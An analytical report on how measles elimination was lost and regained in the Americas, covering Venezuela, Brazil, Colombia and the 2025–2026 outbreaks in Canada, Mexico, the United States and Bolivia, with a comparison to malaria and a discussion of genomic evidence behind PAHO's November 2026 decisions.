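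During the New York outbreak of 2018 and 2019, R was 6.2 in the first week, close to the 5.0 in the example above. It averaged 2.0 over the next two weeks and then stayed around 1 for the following ten months. At least 18 separate importations fed the outbreak, which ended after 10.6 months. Mathis and colleagues conclude from it that measles can become endemic again without a large population to sustain it, if control measures are strong enough to stop an outbreak from growing quickly but too weak to end it. An outbreak with an R of 5 and no controls would soon run out of people to infect. Slowing it saves many people from measles, but also prolongs the chain of transmission towards the 12-month limit.

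Even county averages can hide local measles risk. *The hidden map of measles risk* (2026) assembled vaccination data for 50,000 US schools. Note's *County surveillance failed to detect that measles transmission reached epidemic threshold* reports that transmission risk in those schools passed the epidemic threshold two to three years before the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026, while county estimates always stayed below it. A health department that relied on the county estimates would have had no warning.

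### Why malaria has stayed away more reliably

Malaria has been much less likely than measles to return after elimination. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen et al., 2013) compared countries that had tried to eliminate malaria. It later resurged in 36 of the 49 that failed but in only four of the 50 that succeeded, and two of those four have since eliminated it again. Merely reducing malaria to a low level did not give the same protection. Sri Lanka got down to six locally acquired cases and had more than 500,000 six years later.

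Imported cases usually die out when R, the average number of people each case infects, is far below 1. In 30 countries with usable data, Smith and colleagues counted 249,250 imported cases and only 4,993 acquired locally. Their average estimate of R was about 0.04, and 85% of the yearly estimates were below 0.01. A thousand importations lead to about 40 further cases when R is 0.04, but about 3,500 at the US measles estimate of 0.78.

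The reason R fell so far is less clear, since these countries still have mosquitoes that can carry malaria and few keep up special measures against it. Selection probably explains some of the difference, because the countries that succeeded were richer and had less malaria to begin with. But wealth and starting levels only partly predicted which countries had a resurgence. Better housing and urban growth reduce contact between people and mosquitoes, and health services give patients drugs that make them less infectious. Infected travellers also tend to arrive in places where malaria spreads poorly.

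Loss of immunity has opposite effects on malaria and measles. People who grow up with malaria can carry the parasite without feeling ill. Once a country has eliminated malaria, nearly everyone who catches it gets a fever and seeks treatment, which makes cases easier to find and cure. With measles, immunity keeps R below 1, so losing it brings the disease back.

Even when the average R is below 1, R can exceed 1 in particular places. In one area close to eliminating malaria, average R had to fall to 0.22 before the chance of any individual value exceeding 1 dropped below 5%, according to *Estimating spatiotemporally varying malaria reproduction numbers in a near elimination setting*. The equivalent figure for measles would depend on how unevenly it spreads, but no country in the table above had an average close to 0.22. Vaccination alone could not bring measles that low. If every person in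 a country received a 97% effective vaccine, R would still be 0.36 for an R0 of 12 and 0.54 for an R0 of 18, before any reduction from isolation and contact tracing. The US estimate of 0.52 for 2001 to 2011 was therefore already near the lowest that vaccination alone could achieve.

Suppressing measles takes continued vaccination because every newborn is a new person who can catch it, whereas better housing and larger cities keep suppressing malaria with little further effort. *Assessing the transmissibility and outbreak risk of measles in the United States* projects that R, the average number of people each case infects, could pass 1 in the US within five years if vaccination coverage fell by 10%, and within two years if it fell by half.

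## How transmission was re-established in Venezuela and Brazil

Nine months after experts declared the Americas free of endemic measles, the virus began to spread in Bolívar, a mining state in south-eastern Venezuela. Venezuela did not end the outbreak within 12 months. People leaving the country carried the virus into northern Brazil, where it also spread for about a year. A larger epidemic then began in São Paulo. The Americas regained their elimination status in November 2024.

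### The outbreak in Venezuela

Health workers reported the first cases around 1 July 2017, most in a single municipality, Caroní. The virus belonged to a lineage of genotype D8 named after Hulu Langat, the Malaysian district where laboratories recorded it in 2011. *Resurgence of Vaccine-Preventable Diseases in Venezuela as a Regional Public Health Threat* (Paniz-Mondolfi, Tami et al., 2019) suggests that illegal mining helped the virus spread. As jobs disappeared elsewhere, people from all over Venezuela went to work in the mines, caught measles in the camps and took it home. By October 2018 the virus had reached Caracas, the Orinoco Delta and the Colombian border.

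Venezuela confirmed 727 measles cases in 2017, 5,779 in 2018 and 548 in 2019, a total of 7,054, according to PAHO's *Epidemiological Update* (2020) of 24 January. PAHO's *Epidemiological Update* (2019) of 13 December gives an interim figure of 552 for 2019. Ropero and colleagues give 1,722 for 2019, which can't be right, because their yearly figures add up to 8,248 but they also put the total at 7,054. The number probably belongs to 2017. PAHO reports 1,722 suspected cases between July and December of that year, 727 of which were confirmed.

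The January update puts deaths at 84, but its breakdown by year and state adds up to 80, the number given in Muro's *A comprehensive approach to achieving reverification of measles elimination in Venezuela, 2019-2023*. The true number was probably higher. Paniz-Mondolfi and colleagues cite reports of about 100 deaths among Indigenous infants and children in one municipality of the Orinoco Delta in 2018, while PAHO reported 33 deaths for the whole state that year. Even on PAHO's figures, Indigenous people made up 541 of the 5,779 cases in 2018 but 62 of the 75 deaths. About one in nine Indigenous patients died, compared with one in 400 other patients. Unrecorded mild cases in remote villages may explain part of that gap.

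### Why Venezuela did not stop it in time

Venezuela had ended an earlier outbreak in February 2007 with a mass vaccination campaign. By 2017, much of the health service behind that campaign was gone. Interruptions to vaccination had been growing since 2010, and the health ministry last reported second-dose coverage of 52%. In seven municipalities of the Venezuelan Amazon, measles vaccination coverage ranged from 5.2% to 66.6%. If R0 is 12 and a single dose protects 93% of the children who receive it, even 66.6% coverage would leave R at 4.6 among children.

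The economic crisis also weakened the services needed to contain an outbreak. Annual inflation passed 46,000%, public hospitals had only 30% of the basic drugs for infectious diseases, and trained staff were leaving the country. The government published no national epidemiological bulletin after 2016. Diphtheria, which routine childhood vaccination also prevents, had already returned in July 2016 after 24 years without a reported case. Like measles, it appeared first in Bolívar. *Health crisis in Venezuela* attributes the return of both diseases to vaccine shortages and a lack of vaccination programmes.

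Venezuela began its main vaccination campaign in April 2018, more than nine months after the first cases, and focused at first on the nine worst-affected states. By then the virus had passed through about 25 generations of transmission. The outbreak reached the 12-month limit less than three months later, and Venezuela lost its elimination status in mid-2018. The campaign expanded to all 24 states and ran until May 2019.

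An earlier campaign would have faced the same shortages, so it is hard to say how much it could have achieved, but it would have had a much smaller outbreak to contain. Venezuela confirmed fewer than a thousand cases in the first six months, and most of the early ones were in one municipality. In the following year it confirmed eight times as many, across most of the country.

The official total, about one person in 4,500, is small for an outbreak that lasted 111 weeks. Measles with an R well above 1 throughout the country would have infected hundreds of thousands. Surveillance certainly missed cases, but probably not that many. More likely, most Venezuelans were still immune from earlier campaigns and past infection, and the virus survived by moving from one immunity gap to the next. The states with the most cases changed over time, which fits this explanation. Bolívar, where the outbreak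 began, had only one of the 548 confirmed cases in 2019, while Zulia and Anzoátegui had 508.

### Migration and the spread to northern Brazil

About 2 million people had left Venezuela since 2014, and some carried measles with them. In February 2018 it reached Roraima, the Brazilian state that borders Bolívar. Up to May of that year, Venezuelan refugees made up 68% of the state's cases, and just over half of all patients were Warao, an Indigenous people from the Orinoco Delta. Paniz-Mondolfi and colleagues report that the virus probably also crossed back into Venezuela, entering Yanomami communities in Brazil first and then spreading to those on the Venezuelan side of the border.

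*Measles outbreak* (Elidio, França and colleagues, 2019) gives a more detailed account of how an imported virus took hold in Amazonas, the state next to Roraima. Amazonas had not reported a confirmed case since at least 2001. The paper covers the first patients in the state capital, Manaus, a city of 2.1 million. The earliest was a woman in her early twenties whose rash appeared on 21 February 2018. Investigators found her only because her one-year-old child fell ill a week later. The laboratory did not confirm measles until 23 March, by which time the virus could have passed through nearly three more generations of infection.

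The woman had met three Venezuelan migrants in January. None had a record of measles vaccination, and one had fallen ill with a high fever and reddened skin soon after arriving in Manaus. Investigators reached them about 40 days after the illness, too late for a useful test. This link is doubtful because the woman's rash appeared three weeks or more after the January meeting, and a measles rash normally appears within about three weeks of infection. She may have caught measles from someone the investigators never identified.

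The genetic evidence for a Venezuelan origin is stronger. The virus from the child was identical to the one then circulating in Venezuela. PAHO (2019) reports that laboratories found the Hulu Langat lineage in every Brazilian state with cases in 2018, the only exceptions being one patient in Rio Grande do Sul and one in São Paulo. Brazil's outbreak began next to Bolívar, seven months after Venezuela's, and mainly among people who had just left Venezuela, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if Brazil had imported the same lineage directly from Asia.

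By 3 November 2018 Manaus had 1,631 confirmed cases, all in Brazilians. Migrants probably brought the virus, but transmission continued among Manaus residents. Reported first-dose coverage in the city had dropped from 105.7% in 2014 to 81.0% in 2017, and second-dose coverage from 95.8% to 67.0%. (Brazil divides doses given by the estimated number of children, so the result can exceed 100%.) The case count was far from complete, because investigators had yet to classify another 5,971 suspected cases. Brazil's national count rose from 2,801 in early November to 10,274 by mid-January, although cases in Manaus had peaked in July, so most of the increase must have come from classifying earlier suspected cases.

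The city's response appeared close to what PAHO recommends. Health workers investigated suspected cases within 48 hours, traced contacts and vaccinated the unprotected ones within 72 hours. In April a campaign reached more than 95% of children aged one to five, according to preliminary figures. Weekly cases still rose for another three months. From June, a larger share of patients were aged 15 to 29. They were too old for the campaign, and most had no record of vaccination. Hospitals ran short of beds and no longer isolated every patient with suspected measles.

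Brazil had about 45 times as many measles cases as Colombia in 2018, though it had received far fewer Venezuelan migrants. Paniz-Mondolfi and colleagues report that more than 820,000 Venezuelans had gone to Colombia, more than 450,000 to Ecuador and only about 57,000 to Brazil. Immunity in the places where infected travellers arrived must have mattered much more than their number.

### Where the São Paulo epidemic came from

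The state of São Paulo, with about 46 million people, had three cases in the 2018 outbreak. *Measles resurgence in Brazil* (Makarenko, San Pedro and colleagues, 2022) reports 15,598 cases and 17 deaths there in 2019. Sequencing rules out spread south from Manaus as the source of most of the epidemic.

PAHO's *Epidemiological Update* (2020) of 28 February reports that the northern outbreaks were ending in early 2019 when imported cases from Israel and Norway started new chains of transmission. Laboratories found three lineages of genotype D8 that differed from the northern one, the most common being Gir Somnath. The São Paulo epidemic therefore came from new importations. Because both outbreaks were D8, they would have looked like one if laboratories had not compared lineages. PAHO's January update mentions an outbreak on a cruise ship in São Paulo state in February 2019, after which laboratories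 began to detect the new lineages.

It is less clear who brought the Gir Somnath virus, or when. The first patient São Paulo reported in 2019 was a six-month-old baby who had caught measles within the state, so at least one earlier case had gone unnoticed. Two other patients had fallen ill in early January, before the cruise ship outbreak. The state did not record an imported case until April, and that one came from another part of Brazil. Makarenko and colleagues conclude that case records alone are not enough to determine the virus's origin.

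The virus spread from greater São Paulo along the main highways to Campinas, São José dos Campos and Sorocaba. Monthly cases rose from 57 in May to 5,539 in August. People aged 18 to 29 made up 40% of the patients, and children under five another third. Unprotected young adults had also contributed to the city's 1997 epidemic, so two decades of follow-up campaigns for small children had left a new generation with a similar gap in protection. About 40% of patients reported earlier vaccination, but clinics mostly took their word for it, and the form did not record whether they had received both doses.

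Brazil lost its elimination status in early 2019 because the northern lineage had circulated for 12 months, and that outbreak ended soon afterwards. The São Paulo epidemic, which had barely begun when Brazil lost its status, then kept the country from regaining it quickly, since PAHO (2023) classifies the transmission that continued from 2020 to 2022 as endemic. If the northern outbreak had ended a few weeks earlier, Brazil would probably have kept its status for only another year or so. The São Paulo epidemic was the larger of the two, and closing the border with Venezuela would not have prevented it.

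### How many cases Brazil had

Brazil's early counts changed a good deal as investigators worked through suspected cases. PAHO's count in February 2020 was 10,330 confirmed cases for 2018 and 18,203 for 2019, with 10,893 suspected cases from 2019 still unresolved. The health ministry's later figures, published by the news site Brasil de Fato, are lower for 2018 and higher for 2019. The table combines the ministry's figures with PAHO's figures for Venezuela.

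| Year | Venezuela | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 727 | 0 |
| 2018 | 5,779 | 9,329 |
| 2019 | 548 | 21,704 |
| 2020 | 0 | 8,035 |
| 2021 | 0 | 670 |
| 2022 | 0 | 41 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |

Rey-Benito and colleagues report 30,450 cases in Brazil from 2019 to 2023 but only 29,364 in the entire region, which is impossible. The ministry's yearly figures add up to exactly 30,450, so the regional total is wrong. They also attribute 97.4% of the region's cases to Brazil, Venezuela and the United States, which had 32,513 between them, implying a regional total of about 33,400.

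A separate count supports the correction. PAHO (2026) reports 49,187 cases in the region between 2018 and 2023. Subtracting the corrected total of 33,400 for 2019 to 2023, and the 15,108 cases in Venezuela and Brazil in 2018, leaves about 700 for all other countries in 2018. That is plausible, since Colombia alone had 208 and the United States had a few hundred. If the total for 2019 to 2023 were 29,364, the other countries would have needed about 4,700 cases in 2018, and none of them had an outbreak near that size.

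### Countries that received cases and stayed clear

Colombia had the greatest exposure. Between March 2018 and the end of 2019 it confirmed 450 cases, many of them in people who had arrived from Venezuela. Investigators found that 104 of the patients infected nobody else and grouped the other 346 into 65 chains of transmission. If each chain and each isolated case began with one importation, there were 169 importations, and the formula from the previous section gives an R of 1 − 169/450, or 0.62. That is close to estimates for the United States in years with fewer cases.

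Colombia's last case was in late February 2020, according to PAHO (2024), so it had measles on and off for nearly two years, mostly of the same Hulu Langat lineage. It kept its elimination status because no single chain of transmission lasted 12 months, a judgement that relied heavily on contact tracing. Because most importations shared one lineage, sequencing was little help in telling chains apart, and missed links could have made one long chain look like several short ones. Investigators found one such link and merged two chains. But of the 91 patients with laboratory-identified infections of this lineage, 43 had caught it in Venezuela and 43 had a known connection to an imported case. Only five had no established source, so a long hidden chain among these patients is unlikely.

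Argentina came closer to re-established transmission. In August 2019 a man returned from Ceará and São Paulo and fell ill with measles of the Gir Somnath lineage, according to PAHO (2019). An outbreak of the same lineage began in and around Buenos Aires later that month and had reached 145 cases by mid-February 2020. Only seven of the patients had caught measles abroad, which gives an R of 0.95. That formula cannot give a value above 1, so the true R may well have been higher. Brazil had by now become a source of infection for its neighbours, as Venezuela had been for Brazil. Travellers from Brazil also took measles to Chile and Colombia, and a patient in Argentina infected a mother and baby from Uruguay.

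Other countries had few cases. Ecuador had confirmed 13 imported cases by early November 2018, and Peru had reported two. Chile had 11 cases in 2019, five of them imported. When a young woman arrived in Chile from Brazil with measles in January 2020, health workers followed up 180 of her contacts, even though she had received two doses of vaccine.

Some of these countries could have escaped a large outbreak by luck. If R had been 1.5 in all of them, as in the previous section's example with superspreading, Chile, with five importations, would still have had a 44% chance of escaping, and Ecuador, with 13, a 12% chance. Peru would probably have escaped. But the chance that all 169 of Colombia's importations would die out would have been less than one in a billion. This calculation is too simple, because it treats importations as independent and the whole country as equally vulnerable, but luck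 cannot plausibly explain Colombia's result.

It is harder to say what Colombia did right. Rey-Benito and colleagues, who work mostly for PAHO, credit good vaccination coverage, strong surveillance and quick responses. The surveillance figures support them. Colombia investigated about 26 suspected cases for every one it confirmed, while Venezuela investigated fewer than two. A high ratio suggests that health workers were reporting patients on slight suspicion, although the ratio also falls automatically when measles is common. Colombia's much-praised campaign of 2021 and 2022, which vaccinated 7.2 million children, came too late to explain the result. Manaus also traced and vaccinated contacts quickly but still had a major epidemic. Existing immunity was therefore probably the more important difference, but confirming this would require local coverage figures for the Colombian towns that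 received infected travellers.

Argentina and Mexico may have avoided re-established transmission partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Argentina's outbreak was about six months old when governments began to restrict movement in March 2020, and nearly all of Mexico's 216 cases in 2019 and 2020 occurred in 2020. Rey-Benito and colleagues suggest that distancing may have reduced measles in countries with active outbreaks. Nobody can know whether either outbreak would have lasted 12 months without the pandemic. In Brazil, measles continued for two more years despite the pandemic.

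### How the two countries regained their status

Venezuela's last confirmed patient fell ill on 11 August 2019 in Zulia, near the Colombian border. The government had worked with PAHO on a plan that combined vaccination, surveillance, better laboratories and rapid response teams, as Muro describes in *Comprehensive approach to the interruption of the measles outbreak in Venezuela, 2017-2019*. Its vaccination campaign gave 8.9 million doses to children aged six months to 15 years. Official coverage was 104%, so the true share of children who received a dose is uncertain. Even so, the campaign is the most likely reason the outbreak ended. Cases fell by 90% between 2018 and 2019, and the last one came three months after the campaign finished. Infection may have left few unprotected people in some villages, but too few Venezuelans had caught measles for that to have happened across the country.

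Venezuela then waited four years for recognition, partly for administrative reasons. According to Andrus and colleagues, the expert committee that verified elimination in 2016 had then disbanded, and PAHO's advisers did not recommend a replacement until 2019. The framework for regaining elimination status appeared only in 2022, according to Muro. Venezuela also had to show that it had rebuilt surveillance, vaccinated more children and found money for vaccines and supplies. The new commission granted recognition in November 2023.

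Brazil's recovery is harder to attribute to vaccination. Its national campaign from August to October 2018 was for children aged one to five, so it did not reach the young adults who were prominent in both epidemics. Cases fell from 8,035 in 2020 to 670 in 2021, even though the pandemic had disrupted routine vaccination. Second-dose coverage across the region was only 65% to 68% in those two years because of that disruption, compared with 84% in 2018. Distancing probably accounted for much of the decline, along with immunity from tens of thousands of recent infections.

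The end of the outbreak looks more like the result of deliberate effort. Brazil had 41 cases in four states in 2022, the last of them on 5 June in Amapá, and it held another follow-up vaccination campaign between 2021 and 2023. Measles did not return as travel resumed, which suggests that protection had improved or that health workers were catching importations early. By November 2023 Brazil had gone 17 months without an endemic case, but the commission left its elimination status pending for another year. When PAHO restored that status in November 2024, the Americas regained theirs too, more than six years after losing it.

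In July 2025 measles broke out in Campos Lindos, a municipality in the Brazilian state of Tocantins, after a case linked to international travel. Most of the patients were unvaccinated Old Believers, a traditional religious community of Russian origin. Health workers searched for cases and vaccinated people around each patient, and transmission stopped after 12 weeks and 25 cases, according to *Measles outbreak in a unique sociocultural context*. By then the region was about to lose its elimination status again because of an outbreak in Canada.

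## How measles became endemic again in Canada, Mexico, the United States and Bolivia

PAHO restored the Americas' elimination status in November 2024. The outbreak that ended it had started a month earlier in New Brunswick, on Canada's Atlantic coast. On 10 November 2025, after that chain of transmission had lasted more than a year, Canada and the region as a whole lost their elimination status. Mexico, the United States and Bolivia lost theirs a year later.

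### Canada

In March 2025 Ontario's chief medical officer, Kieran Moore, traced the outbreak to a large Mennonite gathering in New Brunswick. Mennonites are a Protestant group, and some of their more traditional communities live apart from their neighbours and vaccinate few of their children. The virus reached Ontario, which had most of Canada's cases in the first half of 2025, and then moved west, mainly to Alberta. According to PAHO (2025), it was still spreading in Alberta, British Columbia, Manitoba and Saskatchewan by November, but PAHO no longer listed Ontario.

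Canada had more than 5,100 cases in the first 12 months, over twice the total for the previous 25 years, according to CIDRAP's *Measles outbreak in South Carolina grows; Canada’s elimination status threatened* (2025). About 90% of the patients were unvaccinated. Investigators linked all but 157 of the cases to a single outbreak, so separate importations account for very few of them. *Measles outbreak over after 2 years, thousands infected in Canada* (Alberga, 2026) reports that two infants who caught measles in the womb died after birth, one in Ontario and one in Alberta.

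Canada offers the vaccine free and has good laboratories, so it is not obvious why the outbreak lasted so long. Dawn Bowdish, an immunologist, told CIDRAP that the country has too few family doctors, that provinces run much of healthcare separately, and that public health funding and outreach to religious and rural communities had declined. The decline in outreach best fits the pattern of cases, because a shortage of doctors affects everyone, while this outbreak mostly infected people who had never had a dose.

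When Canada lost its elimination status, the outbreak seemed nearly over. There were 23 cases in the last week of October 2025, compared with an average of about 120 a week earlier in the year. But Canada had another 1,102 cases in the first 28 weeks of 2026, or 39 a week. The final linked case came in the summer, and the government declared the outbreak over on 19 October 2026, after more than 6,400 cases (Public Health Agency of Canada, *Multi-jurisdictional Measles Outbreak is Over*, 2026). The chain of transmission had lasted about 22 months, or some 60 generations of infection. As in New York in 2019, control measures seem to have held R close to 1 for a long time without pushing it low enough to end the outbreak quickly.

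### West Texas and Chihuahua

PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) dates the US outbreak from 20 January 2025 and the Mexican one from 1 February. The US outbreak began in Gaines County in West Texas, which has a large Mennonite community with many unvaccinated children. West Texas had 762 cases, according to Healthbeat, a public health news service. Two unvaccinated girls died in Texas and an adult died in New Mexico. The outbreak seemed to end in July.

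Mexican officials traced the outbreak in the northern state of Chihuahua to an unvaccinated Mennonite boy who fell ill after visiting relatives in West Texas. Mennonite families have moved between Canada, Texas, northern Mexico and Bolivia for generations, and low immunity in their settlements let the virus spread in places thousands of kilometres apart. In Chihuahua it soon spread beyond the settlements to farm labourers and to the Rarámuri, an Indigenous people of the state's mountains. Mexico recorded 6,428 cases in 2025, nearly three times the US total.

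Of the 29 people who died of measles in the Americas in 2025, 24 were in Mexico and 22 (76%) were Indigenous, according to PAHO (2026). Only five people died outside Mexico, so at least 17 of those who died in Mexico were Indigenous. Indigenous people made up a similar share of measles deaths in Venezuela in 2018. PAHO's *Public Health Risk Assessment Related to Measles* (2026) connects these deaths with malnutrition and poor access to health services, and warns that measles can kill up to 10% of patients where both are common. Mexico as a whole recorded one death for every 268 cases in 2025, but the risk must have been much higher in some Indigenous communities and much lower for most patients.

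Mexico's second year had more cases than its first but no more deaths, with 12,120 cases and 17 deaths by mid-July 2026. Cases had been falling since February, according to eju.tv's *México, Bolivia y EE.UU. dejan de ser países libres de sarampión* (2026).

### The later US outbreaks

As the Texas outbreak ended, measles appeared in Utah, where health officials confirmed the first case in June 2025 but could not work out where the patient had caught it. Cases in Utah and neighbouring Arizona rose through the autumn and winter, and South Carolina also had a large outbreak. During 2026 the centre of the epidemic moved again, to Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Minnesota and Indiana, and New York State declared an emergency.

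The United States had 5,412 measles cases in 2026 by 12 November, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025, according to Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026). About 96% of the patients were unvaccinated or had no record of vaccination, and one in nine went to hospital. The CDC counts six deaths and state health departments count ten, partly because measles deaths have no standard definition. Outbreaks that began in 2025 accounted for 1,385 of the 2026 cases, which would have made 2026 a bad year even without new outbreaks.

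The table gives PAHO's counts for the countries with the most cases, and for Bolivia. The 2025 figures are from early 2026, and later revisions raised the regional total to 15,152.

| Country | Cases in 2025 | Deaths in 2025 | Cases in 2026, to mid-July | Deaths in 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 6,428 | 24 | 12,120 | 17 |
| Canada | 5,436 | 2 | 1,102 | 0 |
| United States | 2,242 | 3 | 2,260 | 0 |
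| Bolivia | 597 | 0 | 82 | 1 |
| Peru | 5 | 0 | 1,052 | 0 |
| Guatemala | 1 | 0 | 28,543 | 28 |
| All others | 182 | 0 | 103 | 0 |
| Region | 14,891 | 29 | 45,262 | 46 |

### Bolivia

Bolivia's outbreak centred on the eastern department of Santa Cruz, where Mennonite colonies were again among the places with many cases. It was much smaller than the others. Bolivia had 597 cases in 2025 and only about three a week in the first half of 2026, but transmission continued long enough for the country to lose its elimination status. Peru had more than ten times as many cases as Bolivia in those six months but kept its status because it had reported only five cases in 2025.

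A chain of transmission with three cases a week has only about five patients in each generation, so it can easily end by chance. The chain in Bolivia could have survived with so few cases, but it is more likely that health workers there were missing many.

### One chain or several importations

Whether the United States would lose its elimination status depended on whether the Texas and Utah outbreaks belonged to the same chain of transmission. If someone from the Texas outbreak had started the one in Utah, measles had been spreading in the country without a break since January 2025. If a traveller had brought it to Utah from abroad, the 12-month count had restarted in June.

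Routine laboratory typing could not settle this. Viruses from Texas, Utah and South Carolina all had the label D8-9171, but so did viruses from Canada and Mexico. Laboratories assign that label from a stretch of 450 letters of genetic code, out of nearly 16,000 in the genome. Bronwyn MacInnis of the Broad Institute, a research centre that sequenced viruses for the CDC, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that measles acquires one mutation every two to four transmissions. If mutations fell evenly across the genome, a stretch of 450 letters would change about once every 70 to 140 transmissions, or once in two to four years. The stretch used for typing is one of the more variable parts of the genome, but it still changes too slowly to distinguish outbreaks a few months apart.

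Whole measles genomes change fast enough to show how cases are related. When the virus makes a copying error, it passes the error on to every later case in that branch of the outbreak, so shared mutations reveal common descent. The number of mutations also gives a rough estimate of how much time has passed. If one patient supposedly infected another but their viruses differ by five mutations, there were probably ten to twenty unrecorded transmissions between them.

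ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared more than 1,800 whole measles genomes from the United States and Canada. By May 2025, a virus from a Texas patient had five mutations that were absent at the start of the outbreak. A virus from Utah had the same five in June, as did viruses from Iowa, North Dakota, Minnesota and Alaska in May and June. The same five mutations are very unlikely to have arisen together twice by chance. Utah's viruses continued to mutate, and one from May 2026 differed from the original Texas virus by 12 genetic letters.

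The molecular clock is consistent with an unbroken chain of transmission. At MacInnis's rate, measles should accumulate between 11 and 22 mutations over sixteen months, or about 44 generations, with between three and six of them in the first four months.

But a molecular clock cannot show where the virus was, because the virus would have picked up mutations just as quickly in Chihuahua as in Utah. ProPublica found 627 genomes on the branch that includes the Utah outbreak, all from the United States, and none among the more than 400 that Canada had published. Mexico and Ontario had published no genomes, so a virus that went from Texas to Mexico and came back with a traveller would look the same in this data as one that never left the United States.

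Such a detour is possible, since the virus had already crossed from West Texas into Chihuahua, but it would take more than that one crossing. A virus that left Texas around the start of February 2025 would have picked up its own mutations rather than the ones that had built up in Texas by May. Someone would have had to carry the virus over the border again later, in one direction or the other, and someone else would then have had to bring it to Utah. Interviews did not support this. Utah's investigators concluded that their first confirmed patient could not have caught measles in another country or another state, and no later patient appeared to have caught it abroad.

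The more likely explanation is that measles spread unnoticed between the two outbreaks. Continuous spread is hard to prove when infected people never see a doctor, but a CDC investigator heard that people near the Utah-Arizona border had rashes in June 2025 and declined tests. ABC15, an Arizona television station, reported that genetic studies in the two states also pointed to considerable undetected spread.

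US officials were slow to accept the connection. In November 2025 the CDC's acting leader said that early genetic analysis suggested no direct link between Utah and Texas. The agency later told ProPublica, correctly, that sequencing alone cannot establish continuous transmission, but would not say whether it had linked any Utah case to a foreign outbreak. Daniel Salas of PAHO said the United States was trying to use genomes to replace missing evidence from case investigations, which no country had tried before. PAHO first invited the United States and Mexico to a review on 13 April 2026, then moved it to the commission's regular meeting in November.

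By then the argument about Texas mattered less. The Utah outbreak passed one year in June 2026, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘A very sad moment’: U.S. has lost measles elimination status* (2026), and nearly all of its published genomes were on one branch of the virus's family tree. To keep its elimination status in November, the United States would have needed evidence of new importations both before and during the Utah outbreak.

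The rule for losing elimination status is somewhat arbitrary, since finding one infected traveller could have saved a country's status. Alberto Severini, a retired virologist from Canada's public health agency, told ProPublica that finding such a traveller would not change the fact that measles had been spreading in the United States for over a year. He is right about the risk to Americans, but the rule is still useful because it lets countries that stop each importation quickly keep their status.

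### The decisions of November 2026

The commission met from 10 to 13 November 2026. It had two analyses for the United States, one by the CDC and one by an independent group of measles experts. Xinhua reports that the commission concluded that the same genotype and lineage had circulated without interruption for 12 months or more in Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. PAHO's Director, Jarbas Barbosa, accepted its recommendation, and PAHO (2026) announced the three withdrawals on 17 November.

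In the statements quoted in ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026), the US government did not dispute the finding but played down the importance of the status. "The measles elimination designation is not what protects Americans. Vaccination does," said Erica Schwartz, the CDC's director, who added that the agency had put $100 million into state and local health departments. Her statement was milder than her colleagues' comments earlier in the year. According to HealthDay, Ralph Abraham, then the CDC's principal deputy director, called the surge a cost of doing business and described some communities' choice not to vaccinate as "their personal freedom".

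At the same meeting, PAHO recognised that Canada had interrupted the chain of transmission that began in New Brunswick, and Barbosa said that the country had reported no new cases for 60 days (Alberga, 2026, *Canada makes progress toward measles-free designation as U.S., Mexico status revoked*). To regain its status, Canada now has to keep that strain from spreading for at least 12 consecutive months. The last linked case was more than two months before 19 October 2026, so Canada could reach 12 months around August 2027 and might regain its status at the commission's meeting that November, though it could take longer, as it did for Brazil.

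Cases imported from the United States or Mexico could also make the evidence harder to interpret. If a traveller brings D8-9171 back next spring, Canadian laboratories will have to show that the case isn't a continuation of the old chain of transmission. Canada has published hundreds of whole genomes, which should help, but none came from Ontario, the province with the most cases early in the outbreak.

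### Guatemala and the regional total

Guatemala had the largest outbreak but kept its elimination status. By mid-July 2026 it had had about one case for every 650 people, roughly six times as many, relative to population, as Venezuela had in more than two years. Of the first 26 people who died, 11 were babies under one. PAHO's advisers had warned about the country's unprotected children as early as 1999. If transmission continues into early 2027, Guatemala will probably become the fifth country to lose its status.

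Three of Guatemala's neighbours, Belize, El Salvador and Honduras, had 63 measles cases between them by mid-July. The fourth, Mexico, already had a large epidemic of its own.

By 13 November 2026 PAHO had confirmed 58,213 cases and 82 deaths in the Americas, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). The case count must be for 2026 alone, because 2025 and the first half of 2026 together had more than 60,000 cases.

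The region averaged about 1,600 cases a week up to mid-July 2026 and about 770 a week afterwards. Some recent cases may still be missing, but the decline is probably real. In the United States, however, the average rose from about 80 cases a week to about 185, with 230 added in the week before the commission's decision.

### Importation and falling coverage as causes

Each of these outbreaks began with an imported virus, since the region had no endemic measles in late 2024. In November 2025, Barbosa described most of the active outbreaks as the result of imported cases but noted that not all of them had become sustained (PAHO, 2025). Paraguay, Argentina and Brazil also had imported measles, but they stopped it. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, cases fell from 49 to none in Paraguay, from 36 to one in Argentina, and from 38 to eight in Brazil.

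Rising measles elsewhere did not cause the surge of 2026 either. Countries worldwide had reported 186,168 cases by July, 12% more than in the same period of 2025, but cases outside the Americas had fallen by roughly a tenth. The Americas accounted for nearly a quarter of the world total, up from fewer than one in a thousand cases in 2008. The region had become a major source of the measles that its own countries imported.

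Importation explains more of the US resurgence than most accounts allow. *US Stands To Lose Measles Elimination Status* (Samantaroy, 2026) blames the outbreaks on plummeting vaccination rates. Yet about 10% of US cases in 2025 were imported, or roughly 230, compared with about 65 a year between 2017 and 2019. Each importation led to about ten cases in 2025 and about nine in the earlier period, so most of the increase came from more infected people arriving, as one would expect with epidemics in both Canada and Mexico. In early 2026, the imported share fell to 6% and each importation led to about 17 cases. These figures are rough because investigators do not find every infected traveller, but they suggest that outbreaks in neighbouring countries did much to start the US resurgence and that local spread then became the main cause.

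Lower coverage made local spread easier. The share of US kindergarten children with the measles vaccine fell from 95.2% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92.4% in 2025–2026, so the unvaccinated share rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%. If the whole population had the same coverage as those kindergarten classes, R would go from 0.92 to 1.24, assuming an R0 of 12 and a vaccine that protects 97% of recipients. Coverage across the whole country changed less, because most Americans left kindergarten long ago.

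The pandemic doesn't fully explain the return of measles. Adults aged 20 and over made up 41% of US patients in 2026, and all of them were too old to have missed a kindergarten vaccination after 2019. Many must have gone unprotected for decades, in communities that measles had not reached before. Falling vaccination coverage among young children probably made outbreaks easier to start and harder to stop, but it added to gaps in immunity that existed before the pandemic.

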